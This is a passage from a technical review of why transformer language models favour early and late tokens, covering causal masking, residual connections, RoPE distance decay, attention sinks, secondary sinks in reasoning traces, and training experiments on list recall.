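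An encoding that favours nearby tokens works against this preference. If the encoding lowers each attention score by m for every token of distance, they calculate that influence peaks at a distance of about t/(e^m − 1), where t increases by one with each layer. At m = 0.8, the value they used in the experiments, each extra layer moves the peak back by about 0.8 tokens. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect.

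These experiments support primacy but not the whole early-and-late pattern. A U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only in networks that had a positional encoding and were trained on data with the answer at either the first or the last position. The summary in MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* announces the root cause of position bias but also attributes some of the bias to training data.

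### How residual connections preserve the last token

Masking alone leaves the last token with the least influence, so it doesn't explain the late half of the pattern. Residual connections account for that half, because each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it.

Suppose each layer's result in the four-token example is half residual and half attention. After two layers, a quarter of the last token's final vector has passed through both residual connections, half has gone through attention once, and a quarter has gone through it twice. The first part contains only the last token, the second is an even mixture of all four, and the third has the shares calculated above. Adding the three parts gives the four tokens shares of 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, in order, so the first and last tokens already have the largest shares.

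The result depends on how much of each layer's output comes from attention. Extending the same calculation to ten layers gives the lower half of this table.

| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Half | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | Half | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | One tenth | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

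With ten layers and an even split between attention and the residual connection, the last token's own signal almost disappears. The U shape returns when attention contributes only a tenth of each layer. In both U-shaped rows, information goes through attention once on average (2 × 0.5 and 10 × 0.1), compared with five times in the row between them (10 × 0.5).

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in very deep networks, under bounds similar to those of Wu and colleagues, influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of attention's shares over the layers grows without limit. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some influence. Residual connections can therefore produce the late half of the pattern in a deep model only if attention changes each vector fairly little.

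### The pattern in untrained models

The strongest evidence that the architecture is sufficient comes from models with random weights. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula for the influence on the last token when attention is uniform. Let x be a token's position, from 0 at the start of a long input to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the influence density is

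ρ(x) = [ln(1/x)]^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere, as in the example. With more layers it rises without limit towards the start and falls to zero at the end. If attention contributes a share α of each layer, the formula becomes

ρ(x) = (1−α)^H δ(1−x) + Σ C(H,r) α^r (1−α)^(H−r) [ln(1/x)]^(r−1) / (r−1)!

where the sum runs from r = 1 to H. Here r is the number of layers in which information goes through attention, and C(H,r) is the number of ways to choose those layers. The δ term is a spike at the last token, from information that went through residual connections only.

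The spike is one token wide. Everywhere else, the formula gives a curve that falls steadily from the start of the input to the end. The formula therefore explains why the last token has a lot of influence, but not why the last few hundred tokens should have a lot too.

Chowdhury also describes a "dead zone" in the middle, where influence shrinks with the factorial of H − 1. That description fits the formula without residual connections much better than the one with them. With 24 layers and α = 0.1, the formula with residual connections gives a token halfway through the input about 0.46 times an equal share, which is low but not close to zero. In Chowdhury's measurements of an untrained model, the highest influence was roughly 100 times the lowest, whereas (H − 1)! for 24 layers is about 10²².

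Untrained models should follow the formula because their queries and keys are random, so the attention scores are close to zero and softmax makes the weights nearly even. RoPE shouldn't change this, since a random vector is still random after rotation. Chowdhury tested this on an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. He measured each input token's influence by the gradient of the output at the last position with respect to that token's embedding.

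The measured profile was U-shaped, and its rank correlation with the theory was 0.99, as was the correlation between the profiles with and without RoPE. Rank correlation can be high despite a large error, because it compares only the order of the positions. A prediction that ranked every other token correctly but put the last token at the bottom instead of the top would still score about 0.997 on 2,048 positions. The Wasserstein distance is more informative because it measures how far influence would have to move along the sequence to turn one profile into the other. Between theory and measurement, it was only 0.02. The profiles of untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers, which use a different positional encoding, had the same general shape.

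The U shape remained after training. Chowdhury averaged influence over 200 sequences from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, in the pretrained version of the same Qwen2 model. The ratio of highest to lowest influence had grown to about 1,000. The late peak had widened to cover the final 10–15% of tokens, and Chowdhury attributes this widening to learning. The pretrained GPT-2 models also kept their U shape.

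Chowdhury argues that training preserves the shape because the gradient is weakest in the middle, so a model is slower to learn to use middle tokens. He trained a new Qwen2 model for 100 steps, and the middle of its curve fell relative to the last token. But this run used only 50 documents, with one sequence per step, so it is weak evidence about a full training run. Finding the same shape before and after training also doesn't show that the initial shape caused the final one. If attending to both ends helps a model predict its training text, training could produce a U shape from any starting point.

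### Predicting influence in trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the view on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They changed the usual rollout by measuring how much attention contributes to each layer instead of assuming a fixed share. If |before|, |update| and |after| are the sizes of the token vectors before a layer's attention, of the attention output, and of their sum, the measured share is

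λ = (|after| + |update| − |before|) / (2 × |after|)

For example, an update of size 1 that points in the same direction as a vector of size 10 gives λ = 2/22, or about 0.09.

They compared the rollout's predictions with the measured influence of each input token on the predicted next token, using three collections of text and 256-token inputs. Across the 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.09, on a scale where moving all the influence from one end of the input to the other counts as 1. The distance was 0.62 for a rollout without residual connections and 0.60 for one that assumes an even split, so using the measured shares reduced it by about 85%.

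Both alternatives do badly because they put most of the influence near the first token. A flat profile would be harder to beat. Suppose the true influence on the four quarters of an input is 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A flat prediction misses the U shape, yet its distance from the truth is only 0.075. Herasimchyk and colleagues recognise that a small distance doesn't guarantee the right shape. Their plots are therefore important evidence, and they show the rollout reproducing the U shape in models such as Falcon-7B and Qwen3-8B.

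The positional encoding affects how far these results isolate the architecture. Five of the models use ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. For these, the researchers set every content-dependent score to zero, leaving only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured shares. The prediction for Falcon-7B was still within 0.05 of the measured profile on all three text collections. This is probably the paper's best evidence that a trained model's profile can result from structure, although the distance penalties themselves favour recent text.

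The same method doesn't work for RoPE, because removing the content also removes the positional signal. For the other five models, the rollout uses trained attention patterns averaged over many texts, and those averages can include learned preferences for certain positions. Most of the measurements on reasoning traces come from Qwen and Llama models that use RoPE, so the good fit for those models doesn't show whether the pattern comes from architecture or training. Chowdhury makes a related objection, that the measured shares also come from trained models.

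Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this view more directly by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. They predicted that weakening attention would shift influence towards recent tokens and that strengthening it would shift influence towards early ones. All 24 average changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were usually smaller than predicted. In Qwen3-8B, weakening attention increased the influence of the last 26 tokens by 2.3 percentage points, against a prediction of 7.0. The balance between attention and residual connections therefore affects the profile, but less than the theory implies.

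The results held in two further checks. With 2,048-token inputs, the rollout with measured shares remained the most accurate of the three. When the researchers measured influence by blanking out one token at a time, that rollout's average distance from the measured profile was 0.10.

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so that the same words appeared at every position. They used gradients to estimate how much each position in each layer contributed to the next-word prediction. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the profiles were almost the same for natural and word-scrambled text, with correlations above 0.99. This counts against content as the main cause, at least for windows this short, but a stable profile could as easily come from training as from the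 architecture.

Rahimi and colleagues found that primacy was slight and faded in later layers, while recency grew steadily. This need not contradict the claim that depth strengthens primacy, because they measured the importance of a position within a given layer. Information at a late layer has few layers left to move through, and by the last layer it must already be at the final position to affect the prediction. Primacy should therefore be strongest in the earliest layers, which is roughly what they found.

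### Why the two mechanisms don't guarantee a U shape

Causal masking shifts influence towards the start of a sequence and residual connections keep some at the end, but a token in the middle can still have the most influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues give an example with three tokens, where the last token gives 98% of its attention to the second and the second gives 99% to itself. When information goes through attention twice on average, the three tokens' shares of the influence are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. If a model learned to attend this strongly to a result in the middle of a trace, the architecture wouldn't prevent that result from dominating.

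Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion with a model in which layers and positions are continuous. They derive conditions under which both ends have more influence than the middle, and stress that neither mechanism is enough by itself. They also note that residual connections preserve a preference for late tokens but do not create it. In the four-token example, the preference exists because the calculation measures influence on the last token. If it measured influence on the second token, the spike would be there instead.

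A small experiment further complicates the role of residual connections. In *Sparse attention 7*, a January 2026 blog post, Ziming Liu trained networks without positional encodings to recall the token at a chosen position in a random ten-token sequence. With one layer, only the last token was recoverable. With two, early and late tokens were easy to recall and the middle ones were hard. Adding residual connections and feedforward layers replaced this pattern with an irregular, spiky curve. Because he added both components, the experiment can't show which was responsible. It also measures what a network can learn to recall, not its influence profile before training.

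### From influence to attention weights

The four-token example has a U-shaped influence profile even though the last token gives every token a weight of 0.25 in both layers. Most findings on reasoning traces are about attention weights, so this theory doesn't explain them directly. For instance, it doesn't explain why the end-of-thinking token would attend more to the opening of a trace than to a detour in the middle.

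Causal masking and residual connections might explain attention weights indirectly. If the gradient is stronger for tokens at the two ends, as Chowdhury argues, a model may learn to attend to those tokens sooner. Wu and colleagues also note that attention sinks tend to appear on the tokens where influence converges under their theory. For example, when all tokens can attend to a fixed prefix, both the sinks and the convergence occur across the whole prefix. But this overlap in location doesn't derive the attention weights, and uniform attention has no sinks.

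A token's high influence doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well. Chowdhury doesn't claim that his measure equals retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work.

### What the view predicts for a reasoning trace

The system prompt and the question come before the reasoning trace, so any advantage from masking favours them over the trace. The late spike occurs at the query token, so it falls outside the trace when the query is an answer token. With uniform attention, influence should therefore fall from the start of the trace to its end, with no second peak. High influence at the end of the trace requires attention that favours nearby text, because of either the positional encoding or training.

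Prompt length should also affect the opening of the trace. This prediction is an inference from Chowdhury's formula, which he tested on documents, not reasoning traces. If the prompt has P tokens and the trace has T, the trace opens at position x = P/(P + T). A longer prompt moves the opening closer to 1, where the curve is lower and flatter.

The following table applies the formula to a 4,000-token trace in a 24-layer model, assuming attention contributes a tenth of each layer's output. The query is the token just after the trace, and a value of 1 means an equal share of the influence.

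| Prompt length | Opening of the trace | Middle of the trace | End of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 4.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.04 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The first token of the trace has about 10 times the influence of a middle token after a 100-token prompt, 2.7 times after a 1,000-token prompt and 1.5 times after a 4,000-token prompt. These figures depend on the assumed share, and trained attention is far from uniform. The downward trend is more certain, because with more than one layer, influence falls with position for any assumed share.

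Researchers could test this view by keeping a trace fixed, adding irrelevant text before the question, and measuring how much each part of the trace influences the end-of-thinking token. The opening's advantage should shrink if masking produces it, but largely survive if the opening matters because it sets up the problem.

Chowdhury suggests that any stretch of text between boundary markers has its own smaller U shape. If so, the token that opens the trace could restart the pattern, and the length of the prompt would matter much less, which would make this test harder to interpret. His evidence comes from inputs that joined 300-token excerpts from different documents. The pretrained Qwen2 model had spikes of influence at the joins, but the untrained one had a smooth curve across them. A new peak at the start of a trace would therefore come from training, even if masking produced the larger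 pattern around it.

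## The view that positional encodings and attention sinks produce the pattern

Positional encodings and attention sinks act directly on attention weights, whereas causal masking and residual connections mainly explain influence. On this view, RoPE lowers the scores of distant tokens, which produces recency, and sinks draw attention to the start of the context, which produces primacy. Together they would produce an early-and-late pattern in any long text, regardless of content.

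This view plausibly explains why attention favors recent tokens, though the effect depends on what each head has learned. It mostly fails to explain why attention favors the start of a reasoning trace, because the context starts with the prompt rather than the trace.

### How RoPE encodes distance

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of dimensions and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. It rotates the arrow by the token's position multiplied by a fixed frequency, in radians per token. Rotating both arrows changes the angle between them by distance × frequency, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. If the arrows have lengths |q| and |k| and an angle φ between them before rotation, the pair adds this to the score:

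|q| × |k| × cos(distance × frequency − φ)

For two arrows of length 1 that match exactly, φ is 0 and the pair contributes cos(distance × frequency). A head with d dimensions has d/2 pairs, each with its own frequency. By default, pair n (counting from 0) has frequency 10,000^(−2n/d), so the frequencies run from 1 down to about 0.0001.

| Distance in tokens | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.001 | Frequency 0.0001 |
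|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | −0.98 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 6,000 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The fast pair completes a turn about every six tokens, so it can't distinguish text 100 tokens back from text 1,000 tokens back. The contribution of the pair with frequency 0.001 to the attention score falls for about 3,100 tokens and then rises again. Only the slowest pairs' contributions keep falling throughout a long trace.

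The argument for recency comes from adding the contributions of all the pairs. If a query and key match, every pair contributes its maximum at distance 0. As the distance grows, the fast pairs move out of alignment first and the slower ones follow. With four equal pairs at frequencies 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the average contribution is 1 at distance 0, 0.42 at distance 10, 0.39 at distance 100 and 0.28 at distance 1,000. Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE, cited this decay as a reason for its design, and later papers such as *Beyond Real* (2025) list it among RoPE's key properties. Wu and colleagues derived a decay from slowly rotating dimensions alone, though it is much smaller than the decay from an explicit penalty on distance.

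The effect of distance depends on the pair's frequency. Suppose a matching pair adds 2 to the score of a nearby token. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, a pair with frequency 0.001 adds only 1.08, which divides the attention weight by about 2.5. A pair with frequency 0.0001 adds 1.99, so the weight hardly changes.

### The dispute over distance decay

*CoCA* (2023), a paper on extending context length, restates the formal argument by Su and colleagues. The size of a score can't exceed the product of two factors, one that depends on the query and key and one that shrinks with distance. *CoCA* concludes that the score shrinks too. This doesn't follow, because a score well below the limit can stay the same as the limit falls. The limit also applies to the size of negative scores. If a score of −3 moves towards 0 as distance grows, the token gains attention.

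Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, object that most claims of decay assume constant queries and keys, which are uncommon in practice. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key with the right offset makes the attention weight highest at exactly that distance. For example, with a frequency of 0.001 and an offset of φ = 1, a pair of dimensions contributes 0.54 at distance 0, 1 at distance 1,000 and 0.54 at distance 2,000. A head that learned this offset would give more weight to text 1,000 tokens back than to text right beside the query.

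They also prove that the expected score is 0 at every distance if queries and keys are random. Random vectors are no more realistic than constant ones, since training a head consists largely of making its queries match the right keys. But the result fits Chowdhury's finding that RoPE made almost no difference to the influence profile of an untrained model.

The more useful evidence comes from a trained model, Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of its query and key pairs at each frequency, because a pair's contribution to the attention score can't exceed the product of its query and key lengths. On average, the low-frequency pairs were by far the longest. The high-frequency pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers, where some heads use them to attend to the current token or the one before it, regardless of content. That range is far too narrow to explain a preference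 for the last tenth of a trace.

Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma uses the slow pairs to match meaning, because distance affects them least. To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch without rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs, which are the ones that could produce a steady decay over thousands of tokens. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on one dataset and stayed practically the same on the other. The context was only 8,000 tokens, and perplexity doesn't show where a model attends. Still, if long-range decay were the main benefit of RoPE, removing it should have made the models worse.

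Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, report that the dimensions RoPE rotates through a wide range of angles didn't help three language models answer questions about long contexts. To use the opening of a long trace, a model probably attends to it mostly through the dimension pairs that RoPE rotates slowly, whose scores change little with distance.

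RoPE makes it easy for a head to prefer nearby text but doesn't force it to. The recency window that Yang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B stayed roughly the same length as the trace grew, which fits an encoding based on distance in tokens rather than share of the trace. This result fits a learned preference equally well, because nearby text is usually the best guide to the next word.

The forward sweep that Zhang and colleagues found in some heads is harder to attribute to RoPE. A head that prefers a fixed distance would produce a diagonal line on an attention map, but for the line to start at the opening of the trace, that distance would have to equal the length of the trace, which differs from problem to problem. The head would also advance only one trace token per answer token, and because answers are usually much shorter than traces, it would usually stop well before the end. A head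 that matches content could produce the sweep without either constraint.

Distance decay would also weaken attention to the opening of the trace, which is farthest from the end-of-thinking token, so it doesn't explain the early half of the pattern. A rotary pair with a frequency of 0.001 radians per token completes a full rotation after about 6,300 tokens, but the resulting peak would stay at a fixed distance from the query, so its position within the trace would vary with the trace's length.

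### Why heads attend to the first token

Primacy would have to come from attention sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to softmax, which makes a head distribute its attention even when no token is relevant. The first few tokens are easy to train as sinks because nearly every later token can attend to them.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the content of those tokens matters. When Llama-2-13B could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. Replacing four of the 1,024 with the first four tokens of the book reduced it to 5.40. Four line breaks at the start worked almost as well, at 5.60, so the content of the initial tokens made little difference.

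RoPE doesn't cause attention sinks. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small models with six treatments of position. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight exceeded 0.3. The share of such heads was 18% with RoPE, 20% with no positional encoding, and between 21% and 36% with the other four encodings. The sinks appeared during training, after 1,000 to 2,000 steps in the default setup. Positional encodings and attention sinks are therefore separate mechanisms, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

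In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the key vector of the first token points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens, which gives the first token a high attention score. Its value vector is much smaller than average, so attending to it adds very little to a head's output.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this attention is useful. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token of the context. The first token has the smallest value vector, so attending to it leaves the current token's vector nearly unchanged.

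They propose that deep models need such idle heads because repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's vectors if they had removed the first token. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks barely formed with a training context of 128 tokens but became common with longer contexts.

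Sinks may also contribute to the late half of the influence profile. In the architectural account, the last token keeps its influence in a deep model only if attention changes each vector fairly little. A head that attends to a near-zero value vector changes it little. But a rollout that multiplies raw attention weights treats the same head as importing a lot of information from the first token, so it overstates primacy.

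### The start of the context and the start of the trace

The first token of the context is part of the prompt, so an attention sink there can look like attention to the start of the reasoning trace only if the analyst puts prompt and trace positions on the same scale.

Suppose a 100-token prompt precedes a 900-token trace, and the end-of-thinking token gives half its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly. If the analyst divides all 1,000 tokens into ten equal parts, the first part receives 0.55 of the attention and each of the others 0.05. The first part contains the whole prompt and none of the trace, so its large share does not show primacy within the trace. Dividing only the trace into ten equal parts gives each part 0.045, which is a flat profile.

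Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating the first token, the question and the trace as separate segments. Xiao and colleagues found in Llama-2 that several initial tokens can act as the sink together, but with any ordinary question these tokens are still in the prompt.

A sink could produce primacy in the trace only if it were near the start of the trace. The token that opens the trace is the obvious candidate, since it appears in every response and carries little content. Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens paid it minimal attention on average, but averaging over all layers can hide a sink that exists in only a few layers.

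### Secondary sinks inside the trace

Sinks occur within reasoning traces. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe tokens that behave normally in the early layers and become sinks in later ones, mostly around the middle of the network. In one trace from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 became sinks at layer 22 of 48. These secondary sinks can appear at any position, last for 2 to 22 layers, and draw less attention than the first token.

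The feedforward part of a layer creates secondary sinks. It turns a token's vector towards that of the first token and makes it much longer. The longer the vector, the more attention the token receives and the more layers it remains a sink for. The first token's share of attention is lowest in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear, so they may be taking over part of its role.

Wong and colleagues measure the strength of a sink at position k by the average attention it receives from the tokens that can attend to it:

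sink score(k) = [w(k, k) + w(k+1, k) + … + w(T, k)] / (T − k + 1)

Here T is the last position, and they average the result over heads. To find sinks, however, they flag any token whose internal vector in a given layer has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's vector.

They applied this rule to 30 traces that the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model generated for AIME problems. They fed the same traces to the other models, so most of the counts below come from a model processing another model's reasoning.

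| Model | RoPE base | Secondary sinks in 30 traces | Main starting layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 500,000 | None | None |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 10,000 | None | None |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 10,000 | 1,284 | 11 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 1,000,000 | 75 | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,000,000 | 105 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000,000 | 134 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,000,000 | 33,727 | 7 to 9 |

The RoPE base is the number that replaces 10,000 in the frequency formula, and a larger base makes the slow pairs rotate even more slowly. The count for Qwen3-32B is more than 1,100 sinks per trace. Since each query's attention weights sum to 1, a query can't attend strongly to that many tokens at once, so the rule may be counting some very weak sinks.

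Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, because they become far more common after training on mathematics. On the same traces, Qwen2-7B had 7 secondary sinks and Qwen2-Math-7B had 68,709. But the two models also differ in RoPE base, which is 1,000,000 for Qwen2-7B and 10,000 for Qwen2-Math-7B. Other comparisons don't fit the suggestion well. Phi-4 had one secondary sink per trace and its reasoning version had none, while the base version of Qwen3-8B had 104, not far below the finished model's 134. Secondary sinks are not unique to reasoning models, and their effect on generated text is still unknown.

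The sink tokens are mostly whitespace, punctuation and digits. Wong and colleagues call them semantically uninformative, which is fair for a newline but less so for a digit in a mathematics problem. An earlier layer may well have used the digit before a later layer turned it into a sink.

### What secondary sinks do to a positional profile

A single secondary sink can change the apparent importance of a whole stretch of reasoning. Suppose a 1,000-token trace is divided into ten equal segments and each token receives a weight of 0.0004, so every segment totals 0.04. If one newline in the sixth segment becomes a sink with a weight of 0.04, that segment's total nearly doubles, even though its other tokens receive no more attention than before.

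On a single attention map, an attention sink would look like a step that the model keeps returning to. Averaged over many traces, sinks at scattered positions should add noise more than a U shape. They would produce a U shape only if they clustered at both ends of the traces, which could happen if traces tend to open with line breaks and close with formatted equations.

The counts help to show which findings secondary sinks might explain. Zhang and colleagues found their reasoning-focus heads in layers 14 to 22 of the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where secondary sinks usually start at layer 11, so some of those heads' attention to the trace may go to sinks. Zhang and colleagues' results for the other two models are less likely to be affected, since Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in either. Yang and colleagues measured layer 4 of Qwen3-8B, well before the sinks appear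 at layer 16. The vertical lines that Dong and colleagues saw in Qwen3-4B could be secondary sinks if the heads they plotted are in layer 16 or above.

In the distilled Llama model, Li and colleagues describe the end-of-thinking token as a sink, but Wong and colleagues detected only one sink per trace. If their input included that token, it either isn't a sink or is one whose vector doesn't resemble the first token's.

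### Removing sinks before averaging

An analyst can simply leave the first token and the rest of the prompt out of the profile. Secondary sinks need a test that doesn't depend on attention, because deleting every token with an unusually high weight would also delete any step the model was actually using, and the profile would be flat by construction. The cosine rule avoids this circularity because it uses only the tokens' vectors.

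The analyst would apply the rule separately in each layer, since a token may be a sink in layer 22 and an ordinary digit in layer 10. After dropping the flagged tokens, the remaining weights on the trace need rescaling:

new weight(i, j) = w(i, j) / [sum of w(i, k) over all trace tokens k that are not sinks]

Rescaling each head's attention before averaging can create a false pattern. Suppose one head gives the trace 0.6 of its attention, all to the opening, and another gives it only 0.01, all to the end. Rescaling them separately makes the two heads count equally, so the average shows half the attention at each end. Adding their weights before rescaling gives the opening 98%, which describes the pair much better because the second head gives the trace so little attention.

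It would be sensible to publish the profile with and without sinks, along with the share of attention removed. Wong and colleagues use their rule to find sinks, not to correct averages, so it is unknown how much removing sinks would change a profile. If removing the flagged tokens also removed the early-and-late pattern, sinks would be the likely explanation.

### Models with different encodings or no sinks

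Designs that change only one part of the mechanism could be useful for testing this view.

Some models restrict certain layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. Gemma-4-31B-it alternates between layers with a 1,024-token window and global layers that can attend to the whole context. Attention averaged over both kinds of layer favors recent tokens because of the window. If half the layers had such a window and every layer attended evenly to all the tokens it could reach, the last quarter of a 4,000-token trace would receive about 61% of the attention. A positional profile for such a model should therefore treat the global layers separately.

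Gu and colleagues found that in models with sliding-window attention, the sink stays on the first token of the whole context. Once that token falls outside the window, the first token inside the window doesn't usually become the sink.

Lei and colleagues measured attention from answers to earlier insights in the last global layer of Gemma-4-31B-it. This layer applies RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, and the other three quarters contribute the same amount at any distance. Adding filler text lowered the score before softmax by 3.3%, compared with 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B. The two models scale their scores differently, and percentages of raw scores have no fixed meaning, so the smaller fall can't be credited to the reduced rotation. Lei and colleagues infer that the decline doesn't depend on a specific positional encoding, but a quarter of the dimensions still rotate,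 so the result can't rule out RoPE as the cause.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by learned values between 0 and 1 that depend on the query token. Values near 0 suppress the head's output, so a head can contribute little without directing its attention to a sink. In their comparison, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with gating.

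Those figures come from ordinary test text and don't show where the freed attention would go in a reasoning trace, but they suggest a good test. If the first token causes the apparent primacy, a gated model should show much less of it. Any extra attention that the opening of the trace still receives must have another cause. The analyst would have to include the gate values, because a head may give a step a large weight and then have its output multiplied by almost zero.

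Another design adds a sink term to softmax. The simplest version adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. Three tokens with scores of −5 normally receive a third of the attention each, but with the extra 1 they receive about 2% in total. Xiao and colleagues found that a small model trained this way still relied partly on its initial tokens. Adding a learned sink token to the start of every training text worked better, and the model then relied on that token alone. Gu and colleagues instead gave each head a learned key with an empty value vector, and the sink moved completely from the first token to this key. The weights on real tokens are easier to interpret in such models, because most of the unneeded attention goes to a term that isn't part of the text.

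Layers without positional encoding would give the most direct test of the recency half of this view. Barbero and colleagues proved in their study of RoPE that a head without positional encoding can't learn to always attend to the previous token. If RoPE causes the late peak, then in a model that mixes both kinds of layer, the peak should be weaker in the layers without RoPE. But the difference might be small, because earlier layers can write information about position into the tokens' vectors, and later heads can use it without rotation.

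## The view that training produces the pattern

A transformer with random weights spreads its attention almost evenly, so a bias towards certain positions can only develop during training. Some researchers argue that models attend more to early and recent text because doing so improves performance on their training tasks. If so, the pattern is useful rather than a defect, and different training would produce a different pattern.

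The best evidence that training produces the pattern comes from models that learned to recall lists of words. Training explains recency well, but explaining primacy also requires the causal mask. This view is mostly untested on reasoning traces.

### Recalling lists of words

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) borrowed two tasks from research on human memory. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 nouns.

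In free recall, the model reads a list and outputs all the words in any order, so it needs every position equally. In running span, a cue after the list asks for the last n words, where n is a random number from 1 to 7. The model always needs the last word, needs the seventh from the end in one trial out of seven, and never needs the first 57 words. In the combined task, the model does both for the same list.

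| Task | Positions that training rewards | GPT-2 models | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | All equally | Near-perfect recall, usually starting with the first words | The same |
| Running span | Only the last seven | Recency | Recency |
| Combined | All, with extra weight on the last seven | U-shaped accuracy | Near-perfect recall, starting from either end |

The reward explains recency, but primacy is harder to explain because none of the tasks rewards the first words more than the middle ones. Even free recall doesn't reward starting at the beginning, since the target words were shuffled into ten different orders for each list. A perfectly trained model would give each of the 64 words the same probability of coming first. But if the model always outputs its most probable word, even a tiny preference for the first word will make it start there every time. The strong primacy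 in the output could therefore come from a weak preference in the model.

Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on human memory, which found that starting from the beginning is an optimal strategy when every item matters equally. One plausible reason is that going through a list in order makes it easy to track which words remain.

They also trained models on a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction. The model read 64 random symbols, then a short run from the same list followed by blanks, and had to fill in the symbols that came next. Accuracy was close to its maximum both when the missing symbols came from anywhere in the list and when they came mostly from the end. Mixing the two kinds of question produced a U shape again, though a much shallower one in Llama.

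### What the architecture contributes to primacy

Salvatore and colleagues attribute primacy to a uniform reward combined with a model that reads in one direction. To test this, they trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads the list one word at a time, recalled the beginning best and usually started there. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every word attend to words on both sides, recalled words from all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start at any of them.

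This supports their explanation, but the two networks differ in much more than reading direction. A cleaner test would be to train the same transformer with and without a causal mask over the list. If the explanation is right, primacy requires both training and masking.

The researchers then looked for attention sinks by selecting layers with heads in which the first token received an average attention weight above 0.8. They applied dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero, to the whole of each selected layer. In free recall, accuracy fell most at the first word but also declined along the rest of the list. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped recall curves and recalled words less well at every position, while Llama got worse only near the beginning. Performance on running span did not change significantly.

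Removing sinks therefore removed primacy without impairing running span, the short-term task. But dropout on a whole layer also disrupts heads without a sink, and running span may be less affected because it never requires more than seven words. In GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention at the first token affected recall of the whole list, whereas disrupting it at other positions affected recall only near those positions. This suggests that the sink supports retrieval in general. If sinks let heads stay idle, as Barbero and colleagues argue, disrupting the sinks could add noise at every position, and the loss of primacy would be only part of the damage.

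### How far training data can move the preference

Training data can determine which position a network prefers, as Wu and colleagues showed with small retrieval networks. When the correct answer was always first, always in the middle or always last in the training sequences, networks with a positional encoding learned the matching preference. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned only a preference for the beginning. So the mask makes that preference easier to learn, but it doesn't prevent a network with RoPE from learning to prefer the middle.

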